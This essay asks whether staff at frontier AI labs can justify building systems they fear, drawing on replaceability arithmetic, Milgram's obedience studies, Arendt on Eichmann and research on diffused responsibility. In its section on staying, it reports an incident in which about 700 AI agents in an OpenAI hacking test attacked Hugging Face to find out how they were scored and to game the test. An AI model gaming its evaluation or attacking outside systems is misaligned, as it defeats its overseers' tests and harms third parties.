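Many people didn't believe Hubinger and saw his post as either a terrible public relations blunder or calculated fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). On the second reading, a company that says its product could end the world is boasting about how powerful the product is. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the industry, thinks the companies are engaged in "a ploy for regulatory capture", seeking rules that suit them when existing laws could already hold them liable (Goodman, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, 2026).

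This suspicion is reasonable about an executive who asks for regulation, but it fits Hubinger less well. He wrote in a public post that his employer, Anthropic, had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build. Nolan reports that the company was then preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and the post probably didn't help the sale. Coxon also said that senior people soften their language for the press and sound more frightened in private. Sun found the same pattern when she asked about jobs.

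The belief is also much older than the business. The software engineer Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to shape this way of thinking, was publishing papers by 2008 in which superintelligent AI could destroy all human life. Goedecke says that by about 2010 people in the field were calling the chance of this "p(doom)". They had almost nothing to sell at the time. Goedecke has read these writers all his adult life but finds the prospect "too silly to credit", so he isn't defending his own belief when he says they mean it.

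Some people have also arranged their lives around the belief. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian article based on a New York Times report, describes people in the AI safety movement who are putting off having children, have stopped saving for retirement, or neglect health problems that they expect AI to solve soon. These choices suggest that their belief is sincere. But the article is mainly about a small non-profit in Berkeley and doesn't show that lab engineers do the same.

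Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, offers a weaker reply. It argues that no staged campaign could have gotten Coxon's message more than 100 million views in a day, because an industry able to do that would have a better image. The view count shows that the public was interested, but it doesn't show why anyone spoke.

According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, David Krueger told the Canadian committee that chief executives perhaps exaggerate at times to promote their products, but are scared of what they expect to build within a few years. He said they want something to "defuse the race", and he thinks they are wrong to assume that nothing can. Large AI models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, and Krueger argues that governments could slow everyone down by controlling who gets them.

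Goedecke also responds to a blunter argument that these researchers are insincere, which is that anyone who really feared extinction would be bombing data centres. He answers that nobody can bomb all of them. Another possible answer is that most people who believe something terrible is coming do not turn to murder, and we don't usually conclude that they were lying.

The researchers can be sincere and still be wrong. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cal Newport thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale and that the Pentagon rejected the September warning. Antena 3 adds that professional forecasters put the chance of AI wiping out humanity below 1 per cent, and that some people regard the Berkeley community as an echo chamber whose members share houses, an office building and the same gloomy predictions. The forecasters have practice at estimating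 probabilities, but the researchers know the technology better. Neither group has seen a comparable event, so a good record of forecasting elections or wars helps less than usual.

If Newport is right, lab staff aren't exposing anyone to extinction. But those who believe they might be would still need to defend their conduct. A woman who waves a gun in a crowd, thinking it is loaded, has behaved badly even if it is empty.

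### The case for staying

Some people stay because they think the benefits outweigh the danger. An AI able to end humanity might also be able to save it, and Goedecke says many researchers believe humanity can't survive in the long run without such help. The OpenAI commenter on LessWrong opposes a ban partly because it would deprive people of AI's benefits. The commenter also fears an "overhang", in which chips would pile up during the ban and allow a sudden leap once it ended.

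Some rough arithmetic shows how much risk the benefits can justify. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that a well-behaved superintelligence would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived. Each year of delay would mean 60 million preventable deaths. A 10 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive comes to 820 million expected deaths. A year's delay would save at least as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point, say from 10 per cent to 9.2. Anyone who also counts future generations should accept the delay for an even smaller reduction in risk, though a person who is already dying might reasonably refuse to wait.

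On these figures, someone who agrees with Hubinger about the odds and thinks a year of safety research would do even modest good should want to go slower. Marks says many staff desperately want to. The benefits are a reason to build such an AI eventually, but they support building it at the present speed only if waiting wouldn't make it safer, perhaps because someone more careless wouldn't wait.

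Other researchers say they need to work where the most advanced models are. Some dangerous behaviour appears only in very capable systems. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI, about 700 AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scoring them and to game it. Researchers could hardly have learned this from a much weaker model. However, SMARTmania notes that two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the attack at OpenAI's invitation. So outsiders can study a frontier model, but only if the lab agrees.

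Some safety research doesn't need that access. The Alignment Research Center, the Berkeley non-profit in Antena 3's article, has eight employees looking for a mathematical way to predict what an AI system will do. The need for frontier models is a reason to study the most capable models that exist, but it doesn't show that anyone should build a more capable one.

Another argument for staying is that a careful lab should lead. The strong form of this argument assumes a hard takeoff, in which the first AI able to improve itself becomes vastly superhuman so quickly that nobody catches up. Its makers could then stop every other project. Goedecke thinks outsiders underestimate how many researchers expect a hard takeoff. If those researchers are right, coming second is worthless, and someone who trusts her own lab and fears the others has reason to work as fast as she can. In a slower takeoff,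 several labs would have powerful systems at about the same time, so a lead of a few months would add much less safety.

Irving told Reuters that the labs overestimate how far the race is purely a problem of coordination, and that a company could simply stop by itself, according to SMARTmania. The essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* describes what might follow if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars announced that its product was too dangerous to continue and then closed, which no company has tried. Governments would find the warning much harder to ignore, but they might also admire the gesture and do nothing, in which case the world would have lost one of its more worried labs.

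### "Someone else would do it"

The replaceability argument appears in nearly every defence of staying, and it is easier to judge with the quantities written out. Let c be the risk that the output of a job adds, r the share of that risk a replacement would supply anyway, and s the risk that the person removes by being there, for instance by catching a dangerous fault. Then:

net risk added = c(1 − r) − s

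A positive answer means the world would be safer if she left, and a negative one means it would be safer if she stayed. The numbers in this table are invented. They are chances of extinction, out of a million, except for r, which is a fraction.

| An engineer's situation | c | r | s | Net risk added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her own estimate | 10 | 0.9 | 2 | −1 |
| A replacement would supply only 70 per cent of the risk | 10 | 0.7 | 2 | +1 |
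| She prevents less than she thinks | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| She is three times as productive | 30 | 0.9 | 2 | +1 |
| A replacement would also do 90 per cent of the good she does | 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.8 |

The engineer estimates that a replacement would add 90 per cent as much risk as she does, so she saves an expected 8,200 lives by staying. If the share is actually 70 per cent, her staying causes an expected 8,200 deaths instead. She puts the risk her work adds at five times the risk she removes, which means that staying saves lives only if the share is above 80 per cent, and she cannot measure it accurately enough to know whether it is.

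She does have some clues about r. If a lab offers her far more than it would pay the next candidate, it evidently expects the next candidate to achieve less, which suggests that r is well below 1. It also matters where her replacement comes from. If he leaves another frontier lab, that lab loses a researcher, so the industry as a whole replaces less of her work than her employer does. The industry loses much less if he would otherwise have worked in another field.

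The bottom row of the table shows an inconsistency. People who say that somebody else would do the harm they do seldom add that somebody else would also do the good. A replacement who would train the same model might well catch some of the same faults. Here s has to mean the risk an employee removes beyond what her replacement would, which is small for many jobs.

Replaceability alone can't make a job good. If s is zero, raising r towards 1 only brings the net risk down to zero. To get below zero without doing any safety work, an engineer has to claim that her replacement would be worse than she is, so that r is above 1. A conscientious engineer may be right about that, especially if careful people are the most likely to leave, but she should be able to say what she does more carefully than her replacement would.

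The calculation is different for a safety researcher. If the job's output adds 1 unit of risk and the researcher removes 2, the net added risk is negative whatever r is. Nanda's point that the companies won't stop when he leaves is therefore hardly needed if he is right that his work reduces the risk, and it can't justify his staying if he is wrong.

*It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, a 1975 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, contains the best-known test of this kind of reasoning. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit eats one villager's beans. Later the bandits begin to have moral doubts, so on their next raid each of them takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but each bandit says that he has harmed nobody, because no villager can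 notice the loss of one bean.

Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts in proportion to its size. In his example, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers. One bean makes no noticeable difference to a villager, but each bandit has taken a hundred beans, enough for a lunch. By the same reasoning, a researcher who raises the risk of extinction by one in a million may not treat that increase as zero just because no one will feel the difference.

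But Glover's story doesn't refute the replaceability argument. In the story, a bandit who stays at home leaves a hundred beans in the villagers' bowls. If another bandit were waiting outside the village to replace anyone who dropped out, staying at home would save no beans. A bandit who joined the raid would still have robbed people, as Thompson would insist, but one who wanted the villagers to eat would have to do more than stay at home.

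Safety-minded lab employees argue, roughly, that they prevent more harm by influencing their colleagues than they cause by taking part. Suppose each bandit in a raid steals a hundred beans, and one bandit joins in order to talk the others out of it. If she persuades ten of them to go home and nobody replaces them, she has taken a hundred beans and saved a thousand. The employees' defence is a good one if they really do have this kind of effect and couldn't have had it from outside, but the people they put at risk might want evidence of that.

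Every lab can also make the same argument. Anthropic began when OpenAI employees who were worried about safety left to start a company they thought would be more responsible, according to Scripps News. Coxon says its staff now believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves. Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, claims that dozens of people who do capabilities work at Anthropic would refuse to do it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If staff at the rival labs think equally well of their own employers, every lab speeds up to keep the others from winning.

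The confidence of Anthropic's staff is therefore weak evidence that their lab is the safest, since they would probably feel it even if the lab were not. Better evidence would be something a rival's employees would also have to accept, such as a release that the lab delayed, to its own disadvantage, when its competitors went ahead.

### Whether safety researchers should join at all

People who fear AI disagree sharply about whether safety researchers should take jobs at frontier labs. Supporters say that researchers there can test models before release and argue with the people who decide whether to launch them. If they find a cheap way to make a model safer, rival labs may copy it. Supporters also argue that a lab without such researchers would still build the models but know less about what could go wrong.

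Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, acted on something like this view when he joined OpenAI. Goedecke quotes him as citing "a meaningful risk" that rapidly advancing AI leads to a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". Coxon had resigned from a lab shortly before because of the same fear.

Working at a lab for a few years doesn't have to commit a person to the industry for life, and the skills are useful elsewhere. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Nanda, he had mentored about 50 people over four years. The interviewer counted seven who were doing important work at frontier labs, and several others held important government or regulatory posts.

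Opponents answer that safety staff help the lab as well as the public. A model that follows instructions and rarely embarrasses the company is easier to sell, and the revenue pays for the next model. A respected safety team also reassures recruits, customers and politicians, whether or not managers listen to it. It may even encourage the leadership to continue in the hope that the team will find a solution in time. These effects all belong in c in the formula, but a safety researcher may not think to count them there.

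Samin, one of Anthropic's harsher critics, thinks its part in the race makes everyone more likely to die, and to die sooner. Yet he reluctantly accepts safety research there. "Work on alignment at Anthropic if you must", he writes, but he asks people not to help make its models more capable. Someone who replied to him distinguished whether the company's capabilities work helps humanity survive from whether its employees are trying to help. The commenter was confident that they are trying, since extra money is no use to anyone killed by a misaligned AI. That is a good reason to doubt that they want a catastrophe, but people who want to live still take risks that could kill them, such as driving too fast.

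Samin's line is harder to keep to in practice. Making a model follow instructions more faithfully is alignment research, but it also makes the model more useful. Learning why a model fails at a task may help make it safer or more capable. A researcher who joins on Samin's terms will have to keep checking how her employer uses her results, and she may object to what she finds.

It also matters whether a researcher who stays can speak publicly. Politicians and journalists may listen to a current employee who says her company is moving too fast, as they listened to Hubinger. If she has signed a promise not to disparage the company, or fears for her job, she can argue only with her managers, and the public may take her silence for agreement. Someone outside the company can speak freely but has to guess at what the models are doing. Ladish decided that AI development needed real government oversight,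 and left Anthropic.

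## Milgram's obedience experiments and the "banality of evil"

Unlike Ladish, many people who fear what their lab is building keep working there. Critics of the AI companies often explain this with two works from the early 1960s. The psychologist Stanley Milgram got ordinary men to give a stranger what seemed to be dangerous electric shocks. The philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps, and described what she called "the banality of evil".

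The critics conclude that lab employees will do as they are told even if they think the project may end in disaster. They argue that staff defer to the people in charge, that each step is only slightly worse than the last, that colleagues all seem to be carrying on, and that stopping gets harder the longer someone has gone along.

The comparison is only about whether people have to be cruel, or to want a harm, before they will help cause it. It does not liken lab staff to Eichmann, who sent people to camps where he knew they would be murdered. An engineer who fears human extinction doesn't want it, and may be trying to prevent it.

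### The procedure

For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven, including postal clerks, teachers, salesmen and labourers, for what he said was a study of memory at Yale. He paid each man $4.50 and told him the money was his whatever happened after he arrived. Each participant met a supposed second volunteer, a mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant who was secretly working for Milgram. The two drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner, but both slips read "Teacher", so the real participant was always the teacher.

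The experimenter strapped the accountant, who played the learner, into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The participant sat at a machine with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The experimenter gave the participant a real shock of 45 volts to convince him that the machine worked, but the learner never received any shocks.

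The participant then tested the learner's memory of a list of word pairs. After each wrong answer he had to announce the voltage and press the switch, moving up one step each time. The learner gave about three wrong answers for every right one. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer. The learner pounded again at 315 volts, after which the participant heard nothing more from him.

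If the participant wanted to stop, the experimenter used up to four replies in order. He asked the participant to continue, then said that the experiment required it, then that it was "absolutely essential", and finally, "You have no other choice, you must go on." Nobody threatened the participant, and if he still refused, the session ended.

Fourteen Yale psychology students read a description of the experiment and predicted, on average, that 1.2 per cent of people would go to the end. In fact, 26 of the 40 men did, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. Many were visibly distressed, sweating, trembling and digging their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 laughed or smiled nervously. Another 43 participants, unpaid Yale undergraduates, behaved much the same way.

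In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram describes a version of the experiment in which 40 people could choose any voltage they liked. Thirty-eight of them never went above 150 volts, the point at which the learner first protested loudly, and only one went to 450. Milgram uses this result to answer the suspicion that the men who obeyed enjoyed having power over somebody. It is the best evidence in the experiments that people can do harm without wanting to. But it doesn't clear those who obeyed. In the terms of the Model Penal Code, a man who believed the shocks were real knew that he was causing pain, and once the learner fell silent he was at least reckless about killing him.

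### What raised and lowered obedience

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, and the famous figure of 65 per cent comes from only some of them. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, collected the results, and the table shows those that bear most on the AI companies. (This is Nick Haslam. Alexander Haslam, who comes up later, is another psychologist.)

| What the participant faced | Went to 450 volts |
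| --- | --- |
| Learner in the next room, pounding on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room, shouting and screaming | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant has to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Participant reads the words while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
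| Two fellow teachers obey throughout | 29 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and can be reached only by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Obedience was highest when somebody else pressed the switch. Milgram reports that these participants excused themselves by saying that the responsibility belonged to the man who pressed it. Part of the increase may have come from the presence of other teachers who kept going. The fairest comparison is therefore with the variation in which participants gave the shocks themselves alongside two obedient colleagues, where 29 of 40 obeyed. Eight more obeyed when somebody else pressed the switch.

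The two fellow teachers were actors. In *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, Milgram (1965) had one refuse to continue after the 150-volt shock and the other after 210 volts. Both then sat elsewhere in the room, leaving the participant alone at the machine. Thirty-six of 40 participants defied the experimenter, compared with 14 of 40 who saw no one refuse. One said that "the thought of stopping didn't enter my mind" until the others put it there. Another, who obeyed to the end, felt a special duty to help finish the work because two people had dropped out. Someone who stays at an AI lab after her most worried colleagues have resigned might feel the same duty.

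Twenty-seven of the 36 defiant participants said they would have stopped without the example. But only 14 of 40 people had stopped without it, so if the two groups were alike, roughly half of those 27 were wrong about why they had stopped. This is a reason to be cautious about interviews in which lab staff explain their own motives, even when they are candid.

Obedient colleagues had much less effect than rebellious ones. They raised the number who went to the end only from 26 to 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Milgram argued that anyone who would give in to the group had already given in to the experimenter. So the experiments support the critics' point about colleagues mainly by showing that people are much more likely to refuse when they see others refuse.

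Haslam and his colleagues pooled all the comparable versions of the experiment and found that 43.6 per cent of 740 participants went to 450 volts. Most people in the series therefore refused at some point, though the average depends on which versions Milgram happened to run, so it isn't a measure of human nature.

### Would people still do it, and did they believe it?

Ethical rules now prevent American researchers from repeating the full experiment. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, therefore stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. In the version Burger copied, 33 of Milgram's 40 participants (82.5 per cent) had gone past that point, and 26 of those 33 (79 per cent) had gone on to the end. In Burger's basic version, 70 per cent of participants were ready to continue past 150 volts. If 79 per cent of them had then gone to the end, the total would have been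 about 55 per cent. This is only an estimate, because Burger's participants never faced the much greater strain of continuing.

Burger also had some participants watch one other person refuse, and they continued about as often as the rest. The actor quit alone at 90 volts, before the learner had demanded to be released, so the result doesn't contradict Milgram's. It suggests that a single early objector may change very little. In 2015, a Polish team led by Dariusz Doliński reported even higher obedience than Milgram had, though the shocks were weaker, according to Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?*

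The psychologist and writer Gina Perry made a more damaging criticism after listening to recordings of the sessions in Milgram's archive and interviewing participants. She found that the experimenter often went beyond his four scripted replies and argued with people who were trying to stop. According to a Macmillan textbook, Perry and the scholar Ian Nicholson also found that participants were more distressed, and efforts to explain the deception to them afterwards less thorough, than Milgram had suggested.

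Perry also argues that many participants suspected a trick. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, only slightly more than half said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks. In 2020 she and three colleagues published a comparison that Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata had made decades earlier. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed the shocks were real gave weaker ones, on average, than people who had doubts.

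Milgram had claimed that almost everyone was convinced the shocks were real, partly because participants gave the last shocks an average rating of 13.42 on a 14-point scale of pain. But asking how painful the shocks were assumes that they were real. His stronger argument, in *Obedience to Authority*, is that people don't normally tremble and sweat over something they think is staged. The questionnaire has a weakness too, because participants filled it in months later, and a man who had gone to 450 volts had good reason to remember having had doubts.

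Doubt about whether the shocks were real probably made it easier to continue. That may make the experiments less useful as a study of cruelty but more relevant to AI companies, where many staff, like the OpenAI commenter on LessWrong, are unsure whether the danger is real. Uncertainty doesn't remove responsibility, though, because a participant who pressed the switch while 70 per cent sure that the screams were fake accepted a 30 per cent chance of torturing a man for a memory test.

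### Obedience, or belief in the project?

Milgram thought people who obey come to see themselves as instruments of somebody else's wishes and so stop feeling responsible for what they do. They also become absorbed in doing the task well. His participants read the word pairs with great care while a man screamed in the next room. One participant, an unemployed man of about fifty whom Milgram calls Fred Prozi, kept protesting that he would not kill the learner. He asked the experimenter, "You accept all responsibility?" The experimenter said he did, and Prozi went on to 450 volts.

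The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have a different explanation, which they call engaged followership. They think people continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed his research was worthwhile. Reicher, Haslam and a colleague asked psychologists and students to judge how much participants in 15 versions of Milgram's experiment would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions where the raters expected more identification with the experimenter.

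Burger and two colleagues found in 2011 that participants became less likely to comply as the four replies grew more forceful, according to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*. People who obey blindly ought to respond best to the fourth reply, "You have no other choice," because it is the only one that is clearly an order. But this result proves little on its own, since only participants who had already resisted three times heard that reply. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney later avoided this problem by giving each participant just one of the replies, in a milder online task of choosing unpleasant words to describe groups of people. Appeals to the needs of the research were more effective than orders at keeping people going.

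Participants' words support both accounts. A welder whom Milgram calls Bruno Batta said he "had to follow orders", but also told the experimenter how honoured he was to have helped. A social worker who could not stop laughing as he gave the shocks explained that "in the interest of science, one goes through with it". But the idea that Yale's prestige persuaded people has less support than many textbooks suggest. When Milgram moved the experiment to a shabby office in Bridgeport, 19 of 40 participants continued to the final shock, and in the combined analysis by Nick Haslam and colleagues, the setting was not among the eight factors that reliably affected obedience.

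Engaged followership fits the AI companies better than blind obedience does. The researchers who told Sun that AI would cure all diseases believed in the goal, and many had chosen their employer because of it, so they weren't just following orders. They also bear more responsibility under this explanation, because someone who shares the goal can't attribute the plan entirely to the boss. Experiments on obedience can't settle whether the researchers were right to share the goal, since that depends on the goal itself and on the odds.

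### Arendt and the real Eichmann

Arendt covered Eichmann's 1961 trial and published *Eichmann in Jerusalem* in 1963. The prosecution portrayed him as a monster, but she saw a man who spoke in clichés, cared about his career and seemed unable to imagine anything from another person's point of view. She used "banality" to describe this shallowness. She did not mean that the crimes were ordinary or that he was innocent, and she supported the death sentence. She also rejected the popular reading of her book, that there is an Eichmann in every one of us.

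Historians have since shown that Arendt too readily accepted the way Eichmann presented himself in court. David Cesarani, in his 2004 biography, described how Eichmann became a convinced antisemite who pursued his work with energy and initiative. He also noted that Arendt was absent for much of the testimony. Bettina Stangneth studied Eichmann's notes and recorded conversations from Argentina, where he hid after the war. Among sympathisers there in the 1950s, he was proud of what he had done and regretted that the Nazis had not killed every Jew in Europe. Stangneth argues that Eichmann was largely acting when he appeared at his trial as a dull official, and that he did so to try to save his life.

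Some of Arendt's defenders reply that a fanatic can also be thoughtless, repeating borrowed slogans instead of thinking. That reply may support her description of Eichmann's mind, but it doesn't support the common picture of him as a clerk who just did as he was told. Milgram relied on that picture when he wrote that her idea "comes closer to the truth than one might dare imagine". His experiments could show that people without hatred will sometimes do terrible things on instruction, but not that Eichmann was such a person.

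The general idea doesn't depend on Eichmann. Bandura's prison guard is a better example, and so are the participants who chose mild shocks when they could choose the level. Eichmann's case is more useful as a warning about evidence, since a guilty man would want a court to believe he was "only a cog." Stangneth made progress by comparing what Eichmann said on trial with what he had said among friends. Sun made a similar comparison with AI researchers and found very little sign that they secretly wanted the harm.

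### What carries over to a software company

Fewer of Milgram's participants obeyed when the learner was closer to them. Scientific American describes a pilot study in which participants heard nothing from the learner, and almost all of them went to 450 volts even though the machine in front of them carried a written warning of danger. An engineer who has read a report on extinction risk is in a similar position. She has read a warning but can't see or hear the people AI might harm, so the danger will probably trouble her less than its size justifies.

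But Milgram's participants also had an expert beside them who said that the shocks would cause "no permanent tissue damage". A participant who heard no protest could reasonably trust him. At Anthropic, experts such as Hubinger and Marks say the work is dangerous. Somebody who keeps building after hearing that may be relying on an assurance that her lab is the best one to do the work, but she isn't relying on a false assurance that it is safe.

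Lab staff can leave, often for a job that pays just as well, but that doesn't show that everyone who stays has made a considered choice. Milgram's participants could also have left, keeping their $4.50 and suffering no penalty, yet most of them stayed. Milgram attributed this partly to politeness, their promise to help, and the awkwardness of walking out.

The pressures in Milgram's experiments explain an hour of obedience much better than they explain a career. The number who obeyed fell from about 25 in 40 to 9 in 40 when the experimenter left the room. An engineer goes home every evening, can talk to friends about her work, and could resign by email without facing anyone. If only deference to a boss kept her at the company, it ought to wear off. Belief in the project, pay, and attachment to colleagues are more likely explanations for why someone is still there after five years.

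The critics' points about gradual steps and growing commitment are plausible, but Milgram didn't really test them. Whenever the experimenter set the pace, the voltage rose 15 volts at a time, and Milgram never compared this with a sudden demand for 450 volts. A lab that releases a slightly more capable model every few months resembles the row of switches. But each release also provides evidence about whether the last one did harm, and an engineer may reasonably become more confident if it didn't. That confidence can be misleading, though, because a system too weak to cause a catastrophe provides little evidence about one that could.

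Seeing others refuse could also influence employees of AI companies, but in Milgram's experiment the two people who refused stayed in the room, and the participant had to press each further switch in front of them. When employees resign, their former colleagues no longer have to face them at work. An employee who openly refuses a task and keeps her job might therefore influence her colleagues more than one who leaves.

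In another version of the experiment, two experimenters of equal rank gave opposite instructions, and Milgram reports that nobody gave a shock beyond the point where the two disagreed. A company that wanted its engineers to be able to stop could give someone as senior as the head of research the authority to tell them to stop. If that person could only advise, the engineers would still have just one set of instructions to follow.

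## Engineers who build one part of a larger system

To stop a harmful project, a person needs the authority to stop it and must know that something is wrong, but hardly anyone on a large AI project sees enough of it to know. Participants in Milgram's obedience experiments were most obedient when someone else pressed the shock switch, and AI companies divide work much more finely than those experiments did. This role separation, which makes jobs so narrow that nobody sees the result as theirs, may explain how an engineer can help build something harmful without feeling that she has.

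Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI about the harm their work might do. The participants came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. The companies ranged from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers. Widder and Nafus recruited participants through public email addresses, their own contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals from earlier participants. All but one were men. These interviews can show how engineers reason about responsibility, but not how common that reasoning is.

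### Always somebody else's part

Programmers save a lot of effort by building large systems out of modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. For example, the software that spots intruders at a power station may begin as a method in a university research paper. Volunteers turn the method into a free model, and a contractor adapts it to the station's cameras. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains in a summary of the study that no single person has to understand every piece. As a result, nobody has all the knowledge needed to foresee the harm.

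Participants believed they had more control over the consequences of software the closer it was to a particular use. Those who made general-purpose parts therefore felt the least responsible. One university researcher had devised a procedure for improving other people's models, and was pleased that its applications were "potentially endless". When Widder and Nafus asked whether any of these applications would worry him, he could think only of general ways people abuse machine learning. A participant with a similar view compared his work to making a machine that makes pipe. A customer might use the pipe for gun barrels, but the participant didn't know how he could stop the harm "because I didn't make the gun".

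The machine's maker has a point, since most pipe carries water and a gunmaker could buy the machine elsewhere. But he can still ask what customers want it for and refuse some of them. Widder and Nafus add that a method that improves any model will also improve a harmful one, so its inventor bears some responsibility for the harm, even if he contributed far more to other uses.

An engineer in the middle of the chain built machine translation demos from existing parts. Because the software he built on came from an open-source project, he didn't take full responsibility for it. He also didn't check the translations for bias, since his audience cared about speed and accuracy figures and he expected the next engineer to know about bias. He said that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side".

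Even people who knew how their work would be used found ways to distance themselves from that use. The technical lead at a company that sold virtual reality services to the defence industry was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work. He did worry about Facebook, which supplied the headsets, and his company chose its customers with some care.

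Widder and Nafus thought such answers sounded like statements of fact rather than attempts to escape blame. The translation engineer even began by apologising that his project was too simple to be useful for ethics research. He seems never to have felt any self-blame to switch off. When role separation keeps people from thinking about a harm, it can lower their fault from recklessness to negligence without making the product safer.

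The same people could recognise harm when something brought it to their attention. One participant found it hard when friends asked if he was getting people killed by drones, because he couldn't say that the military didn't use AI for that. The only woman in the study watched videos that a client had supplied for a project it called "object tracking", a name that by itself would have given her colleagues no reason to object. The videos showed garment workers whose day ran from six in the morning to nine at night, and she realised that the system would report a worker who took a break as doing nothing. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away.

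Another team responded to the complaint that nobody can control what users do. It supplied software for detecting whether a picture contained a face, but removed the tools that made it easy to identify whose face it was. Anyone determined to identify people could still train a model to do it, with more work. Makers of a general-purpose part can often make a particular use harder even when they can't prevent it.

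### Harm as physical injury, and harm as paperwork

For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies, whose work included healthcare, vehicles and industrial plants. The researchers mostly avoided the word "ethics" and asked practical questions, such as whether the company could trace a decision to the person who made it. All six thought considering ethics was useful, but none said their company's development practices took ethics into account.

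The engineers thought of harm mainly as physical injury, and some believed that a purely digital product could do no direct harm. The developer of a medical system felt personally responsible for some users' wellbeing. But respondents generally took what precautions they could and then left the main responsibility to users, who were supposed to judge the system's advice critically. Respondents also thought users had little need to see how the system worked. One said this about the staff at a paper plant, and another admitted that they had hardly spoken to the people who would use the product. A doctor or factory worker can't judge a system's advice very well if nobody has explained where it tends to go wrong.

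Six interviews are a very small sample, and they took place before most of the public had used a chatbot. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar attitude at an organisation that was trying hard to change it. RAI stands for "responsible AI", the industry's usual name for finding and reducing the harm a system might do. In 2023 they spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions there, and formally interviewed three data scientists and two members of the team overseeing responsible AI.

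That team wrote templates, trained the data scientists and coached them through the process. One data scientist completed only the part of a template that helped with her immediate task and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another group filled in its forms after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. When asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately answered that the project had none. The researchers suspect that news coverage had taught people to associate responsible AI with race and gender, so a project involving neither seemed safe.

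Their next experiment suggests that this indifference was shallow. Twenty-nine practitioners looked for possible harms in AI systems using short stories written by a language model. Some read ordinary stories, while others read vivid and surprising ones based on their own projects. In one example of a vivid story, maintenance software neglects a lift because hardly anyone uses it, and a disabled employee who depends on the lift gets trapped. People who read the vivid stories spent about ten times as long looking for harms and found five times as many new categories. The experiment didn't cover their later work, so it can't show whether they built anything differently.

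### One model, from the data to the customer

None of these researchers set out to study frontier labs, and some of their findings may not apply there. Widder and Nafus were mainly interested in engineers outside the giant companies that build and sell their own products. A pretraining researcher at OpenAI knows her model may end up in ChatGPT. She has also probably heard colleagues discuss extinction, so she can't easily say the danger never occurred to her. One respondent in 2019 thought the debate about AI ethics didn't affect most companies, "excluding maybe Google and some others like that".

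The argument from general purpose probably does apply to frontier models, because they are about as general-purpose as software can be. *No One to Blame* (2026) points out that dividing work among teams can also leave no one clearly responsible within a single company.

In a hypothetical case, a lab trains a model, and a debt-collection company rents it to call people who owe money. The model turns out to be very good at frightening elderly people into paying debts they don't owe.

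| Stage | What the worker sees | What she can change | Whom she assumes is responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data collection | Totals for billions of web pages, and a few samples, including scripts for telephone fraud | Which sites to include and what to filter out | The post-training team, which teaches the model how to behave |
| Pretraining | Graphs of how well the model predicts text | The size of the model and the mix of data | The safety team, since the model has no users yet |
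| Post-training | Pairs of answers, and a tendency for people to prefer the more persuasive one | Which behaviour the training rewards | The safety team, which will test the result |
| Safety testing | Results from an agreed list of tests, on which the model refuses to write fraud scripts | The tests and her report, but not the launch date | The managers who approve the launch, and customers, who promise to obey the law |
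| Release to a customer | The debt collector's plans, and recordings of its first calls | The terms of the contract, but not the model | The safety team, which passed the model, and the customer |

The debt collector assumes that a famous lab must have tested for this. The tester did look for fraud, but she didn't know that anyone would connect the model to a telephone line and a list of debtors, and the danger came from combining them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes this problem and adds that companies often don't pass on what they know about risks, most likely to protect commercial secrets.

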